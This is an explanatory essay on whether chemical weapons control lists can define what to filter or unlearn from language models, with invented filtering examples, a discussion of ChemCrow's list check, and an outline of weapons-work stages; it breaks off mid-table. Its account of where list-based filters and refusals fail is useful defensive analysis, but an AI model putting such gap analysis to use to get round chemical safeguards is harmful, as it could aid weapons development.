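# Controlled Chemicals or Weapons Know-How: What Should Be Removed from a Language Model

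## Chemical lists and the removal of knowledge from language models

A chemical control list is a published catalogue of substances that governments monitor because someone could use them as weapons or make weapons from them. The best known are the three Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 under which nearly every state has given up chemical arms. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous collection of documents, including much of the world's published chemistry. Developers who fear that a model could help somebody build a chemical weapon can try to remove the relevant knowledge, either by deleting documents before training or by altering the model afterwards. Both methods require someone to decide which knowledge is relevant, and the control lists appear to offer a ready-made answer.

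A chemical list names molecules, but a model learns from text, which can describe a procedure without naming any listed molecule. A manual on how to keep reactive liquids from spoiling in storage may apply to a dozen products, including one weapon, and name none of them. A newspaper story about a treaty inspection may name several listed chemicals without teaching anyone how to do anything. How serious this mismatch is depends a lot on what governments wrote the lists to do.

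### What the Schedules contain

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the Convention, publishes the Schedules together with the guidelines for putting a chemical on them. Each Schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, a precursor being a chemical from which someone produces a toxic one. Going by the entry numbers in the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a visual guide for diplomats, there are 47 entries altogether, 19 for toxic chemicals and 28 for precursors. The guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* grade them by the danger they pose to the treaty and by how much peaceful industry needs them:

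| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries (toxic chemicals + precursors) | 12 + 4 | 3 + 11 | 4 + 13 |
| Risk to the Convention | "high risk" | "significant risk" | "a risk" |
| Past production or use as a weapon is a criterion | yes | no | yes |
| Toxicity and other properties | "would enable" use as a weapon | "could enable" it | "might enable" it |
| Peaceful use | little or none | not in large commercial quantities | possibly in large commercial quantities |

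Precursors have their own criteria. A chemical used in the last technological stage of making a Schedule 1 agent is a candidate for Schedule 1, and one that matters less directly to production is a candidate for Schedule 2 or 3. States must take all these criteria "into account", which is a weaker requirement than a pass-or-fail test and leaves room for judgement and for bargaining over chemicals that a state's industry sells. In *Fundamental Provisions*, India's National Authority for the Convention (NACWC) reduces the scheme to toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial utility.

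All of these are facts about a substance or its place in production and trade, not about what a person would have to know to make or use it. A chemical could be on Schedule 1 even if little has been published about how to make it. The Schedules also list only chemicals, so they leave out instructions for a step that many weapons programmes share.

The figure of 47 also understates how much the Schedules cover. Every entry in Schedule 3 names one chemical, but many in Schedules 1 and 2 describe a family of chemicals that share a skeleton and differ in the groups attached at certain positions. Every chemical that fits the description counts as listed unless the treaty exempts it. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, states had declared 2,236 individual scheduled chemicals to the OPCW by the end of 2023, and the OPCW's searchable database holds 35,942. Even the database is incomplete,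 because the families make an exhaustive list impossible, as the notice on the OPCW's *Online Scheduled Chemicals Database* explains. Anyone who wants to use the Schedules as a list of search terms therefore has to decide first how to write the terms down.

Under the treaty text, the Schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", meaning declarations and inspections. A state declares its activities with scheduled chemicals, inspectors check the facilities, and the rules grow stricter towards Schedule 1. Trade rules follow a similar pattern. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, a state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party to the Convention. NACWC notes that the Convention also has verification measures for plants that produce certain organic chemicals outside the Schedules.

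The Annex expressly states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", evidently because the drafters foresaw that readers would take them for one.

### The general purpose criterion

The definition in Article II of the Convention works quite differently. In the OPCW's text, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals "through its chemical action on life processes", regardless of its origin or how it is made. Toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. The definition also covers munitions and devices designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment designed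 for use directly with such munitions and devices.

To see how the rule works, suppose that an invented chemical, tarvolene, is poisonous, used by dye makers, and not listed in any Schedule. A dye factory with a few drums of tarvolene has no chemical weapons. If the owner sets one drum aside to poison people, that drum becomes a chemical weapon, although its contents have not changed. A government that stockpiles a thousand times what its dye industry could use cannot exempt the stock by saying it is for dye, because the quantity does not fit that purpose.

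The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the Convention lists permitted purposes but does not define a weapons purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. A chemical intended for any other use is a chemical weapon, whether or not a Schedule lists it. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the definition is this broad because the Convention is meant to cover toxic chemicals people may develop in the future as well as those already known.

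It seems a developer could not skip the Schedules and filter text directly by the general purpose criterion, because the criterion depends on what the holder of a chemical intends and how much of it he holds. A document about purifying a liquid has no holder or quantity in this sense, and the same page may serve a pharmacist or a poisoner. The developer therefore faces a choice between a legal definition that is broad enough but depends on facts absent from the text, and lists that do not, by the treaty's own terms, define a chemical weapon but are appealing largely because a computer can check text against them.

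### What the Australia Group adds, and whom it binds

Besides the Schedules, there is the Australia Group's common list of chemicals to control. Australia, 14 other countries and the European Commission drew it up in 1985, when they formed the group after chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq war, as the group's secretariat recounts in the WTO volume. The group had 42 countries and the European Union as participants when its 2026 plenary met in Paris, according to the chair's statement from the Australia Group (2026). It focuses on exports because a state that wants a weapon but lacks the industry to supply it has to buy ingredients abroad, and a seller who checks only the treaty Schedules may approve an order that should have raised questions.

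The list of precursors in the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025), dated 1 October 2025, has 91 entries. Of these, 40 have a Schedule number, 25 are marked "Not Listed", and 26 have a blank Schedule column. The Group gives a Schedule only "where applicable", so a blank presumably also means "Not Listed". If so, 51 of the 91 entries are not scheduled under the Convention. The Group still had this edition posted in July 2026, but the chair's June statement mentions further updates to the Group's lists, so the count may soon change.

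The list is not legally binding. The Group describes itself as an informal arrangement, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stresses that participation is voluntary and that each country applies the controls as it sees fit. Exporters must follow the licensing law of the country they export from, which its government has written with the common list in mind, and each participant makes the final decision on its own licences. Many governments outside the Group also copy the list into their own law. In 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would adhere to it, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. The Group also keeps a separate list for manufacturing equipment and related technology, which comes closer to covering know-how than any list of chemicals can.

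The precursor list gives someone cleaning up a model's training data more chemical names to search for than the Schedules do. Moving from 47 entries to 91 reduces the problem of missing chemicals, but neither list helps find a text that teaches a procedure without naming any of the listed chemicals.

### Filtering and unlearning

There are two main techniques for taking knowledge out of a language model, and they differ in when they act.

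Pretraining data filtering is the earliest intervention. Pretraining is the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict the next word across billions of documents, and it is the source of most of what the model knows about chemistry. To filter the data, developers describe what they do not want the model to learn and turn that description into an automated test. The test may be a keyword search or a classifier, a smaller program that learns from labelled examples to score documents as wanted or unwanted. Developers run the test over the whole collection, delete the documents that fail, and train the model on the rest. If they later find a mistake in the test, they have to train a new model, at great expense, or patch the old one by other means.

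Unlearning changes an existing model to remove selected knowledge. Computer scientists first took up the idea because of privacy law, to make models forget particular people's data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied it to weapons. They argued that the usual safeguard, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, leaves the knowledge available to anyone who gets round the refusal, whereas a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it. They thought filtering had the same advantage in principle, but an adversary can restore the missing information by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new text.

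An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. In the common form of the technique, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

total loss = (loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The first term shrinks as the model gets worse at handling text like that in the forget set. The second shrinks as the model's treatment of the retain set gets closer to what it was before. The number α sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If α is too low, the model also forgets a great deal of harmless science, while a value that is too high makes it forget very little. RMU, the method Li and colleagues proposed, follows this pattern by scrambling the model's internal signals when the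 input is hazardous text and holding them steady when it is benign. They judged success with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, including 408 in the chemistry part, WMDP-Chem. A good method should lower the score on these questions and leave scores on general tests roughly unchanged.

Filtering and unlearning both require a removal target, a definition of what the model should not know, which people use to select the documents to filter or unlearn. This definition should be written down. Nobody can read billions of documents, so the people who label a few thousand examples for a classifier are in effect making rules for all the rest, and if two labellers have different unwritten ideas of "dangerous chemistry", they will train it on inconsistent labels. In unlearning, the same inconsistency creates a conflict between the forget set and the retain set.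 If one engineer puts every text that names a nerve agent into the forget set and another puts medical toxicology into the retain set, a hospital guide to treating nerve agent poisoning belongs in both, and the method trains the model to both forget and retain the same page. A written target is also needed to identify errors, because nobody can say that a filter missed a document or wrongly deleted one until someone has specified what it was supposed to catch.

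Li and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They wrote mostly questions about offensive knowledge, because a model that forgets defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, is less useful to the people who protect others. For knowledge that serves both purposes, they suggested giving the public the unlearned model and reserving the original for approved specialists. This is a sensible way to limit the damage when unlearning removes too much, but it does not help when unlearning removes the wrong things.

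### Facts and know-how

A text about a poison can cover its existence, its effects, or how to work with it. An encyclopedia article on tarvolene might record who discovered it and which dyes contain it. A medical handbook might describe the symptoms of tarvolene poisoning and how doctors treat them. A plant manual might explain how to purify liquids of tarvolene's general type, or keep them stable in storage, without naming tarvolene.

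Of the three texts, only the plant manual teaches know-how, meaning knowledge of how to carry out a step. The encyclopedia article and the medical handbook matter a great deal to doctors, inspectors, historians and people who vote on treaties, but they would help a would-be poisoner only a little. Suppose governments add tarvolene to a Schedule and a developer adopts a substance-keyed target, which selects text for removal because it names a listed chemical. The developer would remove the article and the handbook but keep the manual, which is nearly the opposite of the intended result. A know-how-keyed target, which selects text because it teaches a stage of weapons work, would aim at the manual. A stage is one kind of work between choosing a substance and using it as a weapon, such as synthesis, purification or dissemination.

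The line between facts and know-how is somewhat blurred. A physical property in a reference table is a fact to a student, but an experienced chemist may infer from it what to do next. Some know-how is tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and cannot fully write it down, so filtering text cannot remove it. The need for this skill is a natural barrier to misuse. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers, notes that AI combined with automated laboratories may make chemical work less dependent on tacit human expertise. If so, written know-how matters more than it used to.

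The distinction between facts and practical instructions can be useful even if its boundary is blurred. Li and colleagues instead sort knowledge by hazard level, into general science to preserve, a middle band that their questions test, and hazardous knowledge. Their published illustration puts textbook facts at the harmless end and full instructions and working capabilities at the hazardous end, so the two ways of sorting overlap, but they are not the same. A hazard level expresses how worried an expert is about a piece of knowledge, and two experts may well differ, whereas one can usually tell whether a paragraph teaches its reader to do something. Li and colleagues also acknowledge the difference between knowing facts and being able to use them when they concede that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence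 of steps that a weapon requires.

### Why developers reach for lists

There are four decent reasons to start from a list of substances even if the goal is to remove know-how. They are inferred from what the lists offer, not from any laboratory's account of its own filter.

The chemical lists are public, so a developer can download them without a security clearance and publish a filter built on them without revealing any secrets. A detailed written account of dangerous know-how, however, could serve as a study guide for the people it is meant to stop.

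States have also agreed on the Schedules, so a company that removes text about scheduled chemicals can point to a treaty instead of defending its own opinion about which parts of chemistry to withhold from the public. This helps when customers complain that the model has become useless for legitimate work. The OPCW's advisers want the organisation to build partnerships that make AI developers more aware of the Convention, and the Schedules will probably be the first part of it that many developers encounter. The advisers also warn that future threats may fall outside the existing Schedules.

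Computers can also read the lists. Most entries come with numbers from the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), a registry that gives each substance its own identifier, and chemists have standard ways of writing a molecular structure as a line of text. Both the OPCW and the Australia Group caution against relying on CAS numbers alone, the latter because different forms of a listed chemical, and mixtures that contain it, can have different numbers. American University describes a program called CMF-CW, built by the researcher Costanzi, which translates a chemical name into a structure and checks it against the Schedules, the Australia Group's precursors and a third list of military goods, including the families of chemicals they cover. This solves much of the problem of synonyms. But the program needs a chemical name or some other identifier to start from, and the tarvolene plant manual contains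 neither.

Finally, an outsider can audit a list-based filter. An auditor with the list, the matching software and the training documents can repeat the search, count the documents the filter missed and report an error rate that a second auditor would confirm. Judgements about whether a text teaches a stage of weapons work are harder to reproduce and require experts, whose time is expensive. This is perhaps the best argument for lists, but the audit measures only whether mentions of the listed chemicals were removed. A filter could remove every one and still leave the plant manual in the training data.

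## What a list of substances catches and what it misses

The easiest way to turn a chemical list into a filter is to count names. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training a model. For one of them, they compiled a list of names that called for extra caution, and a program searched each document for exact matches and calculated how densely the names occurred. This method required the least computation of those they tried.

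### From a list to a deletion

A developer building such a filter first has to choose a list, such as the Schedules alone or the Schedules plus the Australia Group's precursors. The developer then has to write out every name the program should look for, because an exact search will miss any name left out. These include abbreviations, trade names, registry numbers, translations and as many members of each chemical family as seems practical. Translations alone take a lot of work. The OPCW's scientific advisers, who were considering how to digitize the declarations that states submit, point out that the same compound may be described differently in different languages and naming conventions.

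The program counts the matches in each document and divides by its length:

density = 1,000 × (number of matches) ÷ (number of words)

Without dividing by document length, a long encyclopedia that mentions a chemical twenty times would score higher than a two-page text entirely about that chemical. Finally, the developer sets a threshold, and the program deletes every document with a higher density. The Convention contains no guidance on choosing the threshold.

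Suppose governments have now added tarvolene, the invented dye chemical, to a Schedule, and a tiny training collection holds seven documents. The threshold is 2 matches per 1,000 words. The numbers are also invented.

| Document | Words | Matches | Density | Teaches a stage of weapons work | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty annex | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | no | yes |
| Encyclopedia article | 1,500 | 30 | 20 | no | yes |
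| Medical chapter on tarvolene poisoning | 6,000 | 60 | 10 | no | yes |
| Laboratory manual on making tarvolene | 5,000 | 50 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Process manual with one chapter on tarvolene | 100,000 | 100 | 1 | yes | no |
| History of the dye industry | 90,000 | 45 | 0.5 | no | no |
| Plant manual on purifying and storing similar liquids | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |

Two numbers describe how well the filter did. Precision is the share of the deleted documents that the developer was right to delete, and recall is the share of the documents worth deleting that the filter actually deleted:

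precision = correct deletions ÷ all deletions

recall = correct deletions ÷ all documents worth deleting

The filter deleted four documents, one of which teaches weapons work, so precision is 1/4. Three documents in the collection teach weapons work, so recall is 1/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 also deletes the process manual and the history book, which raises precision to 1/3 and recall to 2/3. If the threshold is raised to 15, the filter deletes only the treaty annex and the encyclopedia article, neither of which teaches weapons work, so precision and recall both fall to zero.

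Although these numbers are invented, there is reason to expect a similar result in practice. The density of names measures how much a document is about chemicals, so lists and reference articles tend to score higher than practical manuals, which mostly describe the work. The real Schedules, which contain little besides chemical names, would probably be among the highest-scoring documents in any collection. A stricter threshold therefore does not reliably narrow the selection to the more dangerous documents.

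Engineers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one number called F1, equal to 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is low whenever either is low. The filter in the table has an F1 of about 0.29. Chen and colleagues used F1 to compare their other methods but reasonably left out the name counter, because they had designed it to capture only a subset of the harm.

All these numbers depend on what the auditor decides should have been deleted. If the auditor's criterion is "any document dense with listed names", the filter has perfect precision and recall by definition. A developer who reports 99% recall without stating the auditor's criterion has therefore told the public very little.

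Real collections also make precision harder to achieve than the table suggests, because dangerous documents are rare in them. Let p be the share of all documents that teach weapons work, r the filter's recall, and f the share of harmless documents that it deletes by mistake. Then:

precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

If one document in 10,000 teaches weapons work, and a filter finds half of these while wrongly deleting 1% of the rest, it deletes about 200 harmless documents for each dangerous one, a precision of about 0.5%. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out knowledge relevant to biological weapons, a blocklist of terms on its own removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about one in twelve. Most of these were presumably harmless, since dangerous documents are unlikely to be that common. The researchers labelled this version the "strong" filter and also built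 a weaker one. A chemical blocklist might delete more or less, but peaceful industry uses many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, so their names must appear in a great deal of ordinary text.

### Techniques without names

The plant manual has a density of zero, so the filter will miss it at any threshold. If a share u of the documents worth deleting names no listed chemical, recall cannot exceed 1 − u. If u is 40%, for instance, the best possible recall is 60%. Nobody can work out u from the Schedules, and measuring it would require first identifying the dangerous documents in some other way.

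Semantic search would help only a little. The OPCW's advisers recommend it for the organisation's own archive because it matches meaning instead of exact words, so a query about "organophosphorus chemical weapons" also finds a text about "nerve agents". In a training filter, it would find documents that discuss a listed chemical under an unexpected name. It would still miss the plant manual, which does not discuss tarvolene under any name. A developer could search for procedures instead, but would have to describe them, and the target would then no longer be defined by substances.

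The developer also cannot simply add purification and storage terms to the search list, because makers of paint, medicine and food use the same words. Chen and colleagues concede that information about generic scientific capabilities may help both malicious and legitimate users. They consider it an open question how far anyone can target training data to affect only what is harmful.

A text that never mentions a weapon, such as the plant manual, may pose more risk in a language model's training data than in a library. A person who finds the manual in a library has to know already that its technique is relevant to weapons. A language model may also have been trained on thousands of texts about how such techniques apply to different materials, and the people who question it can supply the connection to weapons themselves. The need for that prior knowledge is a reason not to delete every text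 about a general technique, but it doesn't justify choosing which texts to delete by whether they name a listed chemical.

### Chemicals that the lists leave out

A filter can also miss a document that openly names a chemical that is not on the list. Three public cases show why, and a better list would have solved the problem in only one of them.

The nerve agents known as Novichok were a gap that a better list would have closed. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that the Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, years before the Convention entered into force. In 2018 someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a Russian intelligence officer turned double agent, in England, and the OPCW confirmed that the attacker had used Novichok. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding these agents to Schedule 1. Russia objected until other states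 accepted its proposal to add further types of chemicals. In late November 2019 the member states adopted both proposals by consensus, which was the first update to the annex, according to the OPCW's Director-General.

The amendment procedure is quick by the standards of treaties. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains that no state had to ratify the changes, which would bind every party 180 days after formal notification. They took effect on 7 June 2020, according to an OPCW note (2019), about eighteen months after the secretariat's first written evaluation of the proposals. But states were slow to start the procedure, and a class of weapons older than the treaty stayed off its lists for more than twenty years, although the general purpose criterion covered it the whole time.

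A filter built from the Schedules in 2018 would have kept every text that named only these agents, whatever it taught, because they were added to the list later. Such a delay is worse for a developer than for a customs officer. The officer can apply a new list on the day it takes effect, but the developer may already have trained a model on text that the new list would have removed. Developers do not have to wait for the OPCW, and in 2018 they could have added names from the newspapers. But they would then have been using their own judgement about what is dangerous, and one of the main reasons to use the official list was to avoid that.

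The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives chlorine as an example of a chemical that is on no Schedule, that industry uses widely around the world, and that attackers have recently used as a weapon. The Trench, discussing the OPCW's investigation of an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, says chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism, or otherwise to harm people or animals deliberately.

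Updating the list will not fix this, because chlorine would make a terrible search term. A filter that looked for it would delete swimming pool guides, water treatment regulations and a large part of introductory chemistry, and its precision would be close to zero. Governments face the same difficulty in regulating chlorine itself, and they use measures other than listing. The Convention obliges them to take "necessary measures" to keep toxic chemicals in permitted uses. The OPCW explains that these can include controls on unlisted chemicals that might be used as weapons, such as policies to secure stocks and prevent their diversion. These measures govern who holds a chemical and how they secure it, and they have no equivalent for training documents.

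The third case is a study that Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published in 2022. Drug-discovery software proposes new molecules and predicts their properties, and it normally steers away from toxic ones. According to the OPCW's advisers, the researchers changed the settings of a commercial model of this kind, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, including structures related to known chemical warfare agents. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the work began as a thought experiment and became a computational proof, and that one co-author hoped it would be a "wake-up call" to drug-discovery companies.

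Commentators tend to cite this study as evidence that lists are obsolete, and it is good evidence as far as coverage goes. States took a year to negotiate two proposals, so they could not evaluate tens of thousands of candidates. The OPCW's advisers say that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be about as lethal but are not covered by present controls. However, the molecules in the study were predictions, which may be wrong about toxicity and do not show that anyone could make the molecules or use them as weapons.

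The study is also less relevant to filtering training text than it seems. If a molecule is new, no document names it, so there is no text about it for a filter to remove. The model in the study was built to design molecules, not to answer questions in prose, and deleting documents from a chatbot's training data would not have affected it. The danger from a language model comes later, because someone with a new structure and bad intentions would still need to know how to work with that general type of substance. This knowledge comes from texts about other substances, many of them unlisted. Novel molecules therefore indirectly strengthen the case for looking at know-how.

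### Know-how in pieces

Both kinds of miss so far involve documents that a careful enough reader could identify one at a time. But some know-how isn't contained in any single document. Suppose a thesis explains how to store a type of unstable liquid, a trade magazine discusses the problems of moving from laboratory batches to factory production, and a textbook has a chapter on purification. None of them has anything to do with weapons, and each is useful to thousands of people. A model that has learned from all three might be able to combine what they teach and apply it to tarvolene.

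A substance-keyed filter scores each document separately, and here every score is zero. A filter keyed to know-how would have much the same trouble if it also scored documents one at a time, because any harm comes from the combination, not from any single document. Deleting all three would protect against the combination, but it would also remove ordinary industrial chemistry, which no plausible developer would accept.

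How much scattered know-how matters depends on how well the model can combine it. In 2024, Li and colleagues did not assume that models could do this. The OPCW's advisers wrote in 2026 that AI systems can now coordinate several stages of design, evaluation and optimization on their own and keep pursuing a broad goal over long periods. This was a general remark about legitimate research, not backed by a measurement. But if they are right, scattered know-how is a bigger concern than it was two years earlier, and filtering helps least with this kind of miss.

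### Harmless texts full of names

The opposite error is to delete documents that name listed chemicals but contain no weapons know-how. Such documents are easy to find. Lawyers and diplomats write about the treaty, historians about past wars, doctors about treating the injured, analytical chemists about detecting traces of an agent, and engineers about destroying old stockpiles safely.

The *CWC Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), for example, is a manual to help companies that handle scheduled chemicals obey the Convention. It covers collecting data for required reports, keeping records, sound practice in trading the chemicals, training staff and assigning responsibilities, and it includes a sample policy statement that a company can adapt. A filter keyed to substances could delete the manual if it names particular chemicals often enough, and a small manufacturer who asked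 a chatbot how to fill in a declaration would then get a worse answer.

When states added new agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the OPCW's secretariat circulated the complete replacement text of the Schedule, with registry numbers, so that governments could apply it. Journalists and arms control organisations then explained the change to the public. Each new listing produces many documents that name the newly listed chemicals and exist to control them, and a developer who updates the filter to match the Schedule will delete much of this material.

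The OPCW itself may suffer from this. Its advisers recommend that it acquire a secure chatbot, built on a language model, partly to give inspectors quick access to technical information about chemical processes and about production and destruction facilities. If the model's developer had removed all text with many names of scheduled chemicals, it would contain little information about the OPCW's work. The chatbot could also draw on documents that its operators supply, but a model that has never learned what a Schedule 2 chemical is may well misread them.

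Deleting the compliance manual and the treaty annex has no chance of removing real weapons know-how. Defenders of broad deletion sometimes argue that losing some harmless text is worthwhile if it keeps a weapon out of somebody's hands. That would be a serious argument if each deletion had some chance of removing know-how, but it doesn't justify deleting these two documents.

### ChemCrow: a list at the door

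A list can also be used after training, when a person asks a model for something. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant that connects OpenAI's GPT-4 to 18 tools for jobs such as searching the literature, predicting reactions and planning syntheses. GPT-4 works through the user's task and requests a tool, the program runs it, and GPT-4 uses the result to choose the next step. Connected to a robotic laboratory, ChemCrow planned and carried out syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

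One of ChemCrow's tools checks for controlled chemicals. In the 2023 version, it looks up a molecule's registry number in the three Schedules and the Australia Group's list of precursors. The check runs automatically whenever a user asks how to make a molecule or asks the system to make it, so it does not depend on the language model calling it. If the number is on one of the lists, ChemCrow stops and issues a warning. Otherwise, it continues and adds general advice on safe handling.

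This first version relied on registry numbers alone, which both the OPCW and the Australia Group advise against. The journal version, which Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, also accepts a written form of the molecular structure. It has a response for unlisted molecules as well. The program compares the molecule with every one on the lists and warns the user if the closest match is above a set level of similarity. The measure, known as Tanimoto similarity, treats a molecule as a collection of small structural features:

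similarity = features that both molecules have ÷ features that at least one of them has

If tarvolene has 50 features, another chemical has 60, and they share 40, then they have 70 distinct features between them and their similarity is 40 ÷ 70, or about 0.57. Scores range from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets of features.

The similarity warning is an improvement, and it partly matches one of the treaty's criteria for Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2018) describes that criterion as a structure closely related to that of a listed chemical, together with properties that are, or can be expected to be, comparable. ChemCrow compares only the structures. Some harmless molecules may resemble a listed chemical, while a very toxic one may be unlike anything on the list. Perhaps for this reason, the program only warns about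 a resemblance but stops for an exact match.

The check can identify the molecule somebody wants to make. This is useful, and it avoids much of the damage that the same list does as a training filter. A doctor who asks how to treat poisoning is not asking for a synthesis, so the check does not run, and the model still has whatever medical literature it learned from. Lists work better here because the task resembles the one governments wrote them for. An export official reviewing an order form and a program checking a synthesis request both have to determine whether a particular chemical calls for caution.

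ChemCrow's check does not account for why the user wants the molecule. It would stop a poisoner, but also a licensed laboratory that needs a small reference sample, which the Convention permits. It checks each request separately, so it cannot detect what a user is assembling over several weeks. When a question concerns a technique rather than a molecule, the check has nothing to look up. The substance-keyed filter has the same limits because it uses the same lists.

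Bran and colleagues made only modest claims for the check. They argued that extensive safeguards were not yet essential because ChemCrow's risks were similar to those of the separate open-source tools, but that this should change if someone added tools with notable new risks. This was reasonable for a research prototype. In 2026, the OPCW's advisers wrote about commercial and public services for planning syntheses, and listed screening for prohibited chemicals as only one possible measure. Others include verifying who the users are and what they intend, testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and watching for repeated or escalating risky requests. The Convention defines chemical weapons partly by purpose, and these measures come closer to assessing purpose than any comparison of molecules could.

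### The best case for lists

A public, treaty-based list is attractive because it is clear, has legal authority and leaves the developer little discretion. A company that followed such a list could not quietly extend its filter to material that embarrassed it, and critics could hold the company to a public standard.

The claim that a list is clear is true of chemicals but much less true of documents. Tarvolene is clearly on the list, but whether to remove a page that mentions it three times depends on the threshold. The developer chooses the threshold and the list, and decides how to treat spellings and chemical families. In the seven-document example, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 15 cut recall from 2/3 to zero with the same list. The developer therefore still has a good deal of discretion, and it is less visible than it would be in a written policy, since few members of the public will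 ask a company for its match density.

States gave the Schedules legal authority for monitoring certain chemicals, not for stopping people or models from reading about them. The OPCW itself publishes many documents that name these chemicals, so it would be odd for a company to cite the OPCW's Schedules as its reason for deleting those documents. The dispute over the 2019 additions also shows that the list reflects negotiation as well as danger, so a developer who adopts it still relies on judgment calls, which governments have made.

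A name count can still easily find documents that both name a listed agent and teach a reader how to work with it. It should work best for Schedule 1, whose chemicals have little or no peaceful use, because few people would have an innocent reason to read a practical manual about one of them. For Schedule 3, the same count will mostly find documents about ordinary commerce. A developer who insisted on using lists alone would do better to use the shortest one, although it would leave out more chemicals.

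Most developers have no reason to use lists alone. The weaker filter in *Deep Ignorance* runs a trained classifier after the blocklist and keeps some of the documents that the blocklist flagged. This can greatly raise precision but cannot raise recall, because the classifier examines only what the blocklist flags. Chen and colleagues instead let the name count and a classifier flag documents in parallel. This can only add to what the classifier finds, but in their test it brought no consistent benefit. The order matters for the tarvolene collection because a classifier that runs after the name count may clear the treaty annex and the medical chapter, but it will never receive the plant manual, which the name count misses.

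## The stages of know-how that a list does not name

A classifier can recognize the plant manual on purifying and storing liquids like tarvolene only if its developer has specified that purification and storage can be weapons work. The developer therefore needs a second list that covers activities instead of chemicals. Seven stages cover most of the process from choosing a substance to using it as a weapon: procurement, synthesis, purification, analysis, stabilization, scale-up and dissemination.

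The developer also has to know how much of the writing about each stage it could remove without also removing ordinary industrial, pharmaceutical or agricultural text. The judgements of overlap that follow are rough, because they are based on what these industries do every day rather than on a count of documents.

### Seven stages and their ordinary counterparts

Procurement means obtaining the materials and equipment that the other stages need. Nearly everything written about it concerns ordinary commerce, such as supplier catalogues and customs guides. The exception is text about getting controlled goods without the usual checks, which must be a tiny share of the total.

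Synthesis means making a chemical from its precursors. Undergraduate textbooks explain the general types of reaction, and drug and pesticide makers use them, so a developer cannot remove this general knowledge from a model without removing organic chemistry. But a text on making a particular nerve agent will usually name it, so a removal target defined by a list of substances works better at this stage than at the others.

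Purification separates the wanted chemical from leftovers and by-products. This stage overlaps almost completely with pharmaceutical practice. A drug company has to purify a drug before it can sell it, and a chapter on purification may read much the same whatever the product is.

Analysis determines what someone has made and how pure it is. Industry depends on it, and so do the people who enforce the Convention. The OPCW works with designated laboratories that identify chemicals, and police forces and environmental agencies have their own laboratories. Deleting this material would hinder inspectors about as much as it would hinder people making chemical weapons.

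Stabilization keeps a chemical from breaking down between production and use. Makers of medicines, pesticides, fuels and food all need their products to last in storage, so the general methods are in common use.

Scale-up is the move from laboratory to factory amounts. It is a large part of what chemical engineers learn, so a model with no knowledge of it would be of little use to them.

Dissemination means spreading a chemical so that it reaches its target. Crop spraying and medical inhalers depend on much of the same physics. Military writing about munitions that release toxic chemicals is far easier to separate from civilian material, since the Convention bans such munitions and no industry needs them.

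Each stage thus has a large body of general text, which civilian readers need, and a small body of text about weapons. Unfortunately, the plant manual belongs to the large body. A developer who took the seven stages literally and deleted every document about purification would do more damage than one who used the crudest search for chemical names. Developers can use the stages to identify what kind of teaching to look for, but they need a further test to decide which examples to remove.

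### The threat model behind WMDP-Chem

Li and colleagues published such a scheme with the 408 questions of WMDP-Chem. They started from a threat model, an account of how an attacker might proceed and where a language model could help. Its five steps are procuring source materials, synthesizing the weapon, purifying and validating the product, transporting it in secret, and deploying it. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that someone following these steps might need to answer, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

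The attacker in this model has to avoid being noticed by the police and regulators, so would do most of the work outside regulated laboratories. Li and colleagues expect this to make it harder to buy chemicals and do careful laboratory work. They also include explosives, which the Convention does not cover because it defines chemical weapons by their toxicity. A removal target copied from WMDP-Chem would therefore extend beyond chemical weapons but not cover all seven stages.

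| Stage | WMDP-Chem category |
|---|---|
| Procurement | Sourcing/procurement |
| Synthesis | Synthesis |
| Purification | Purification |
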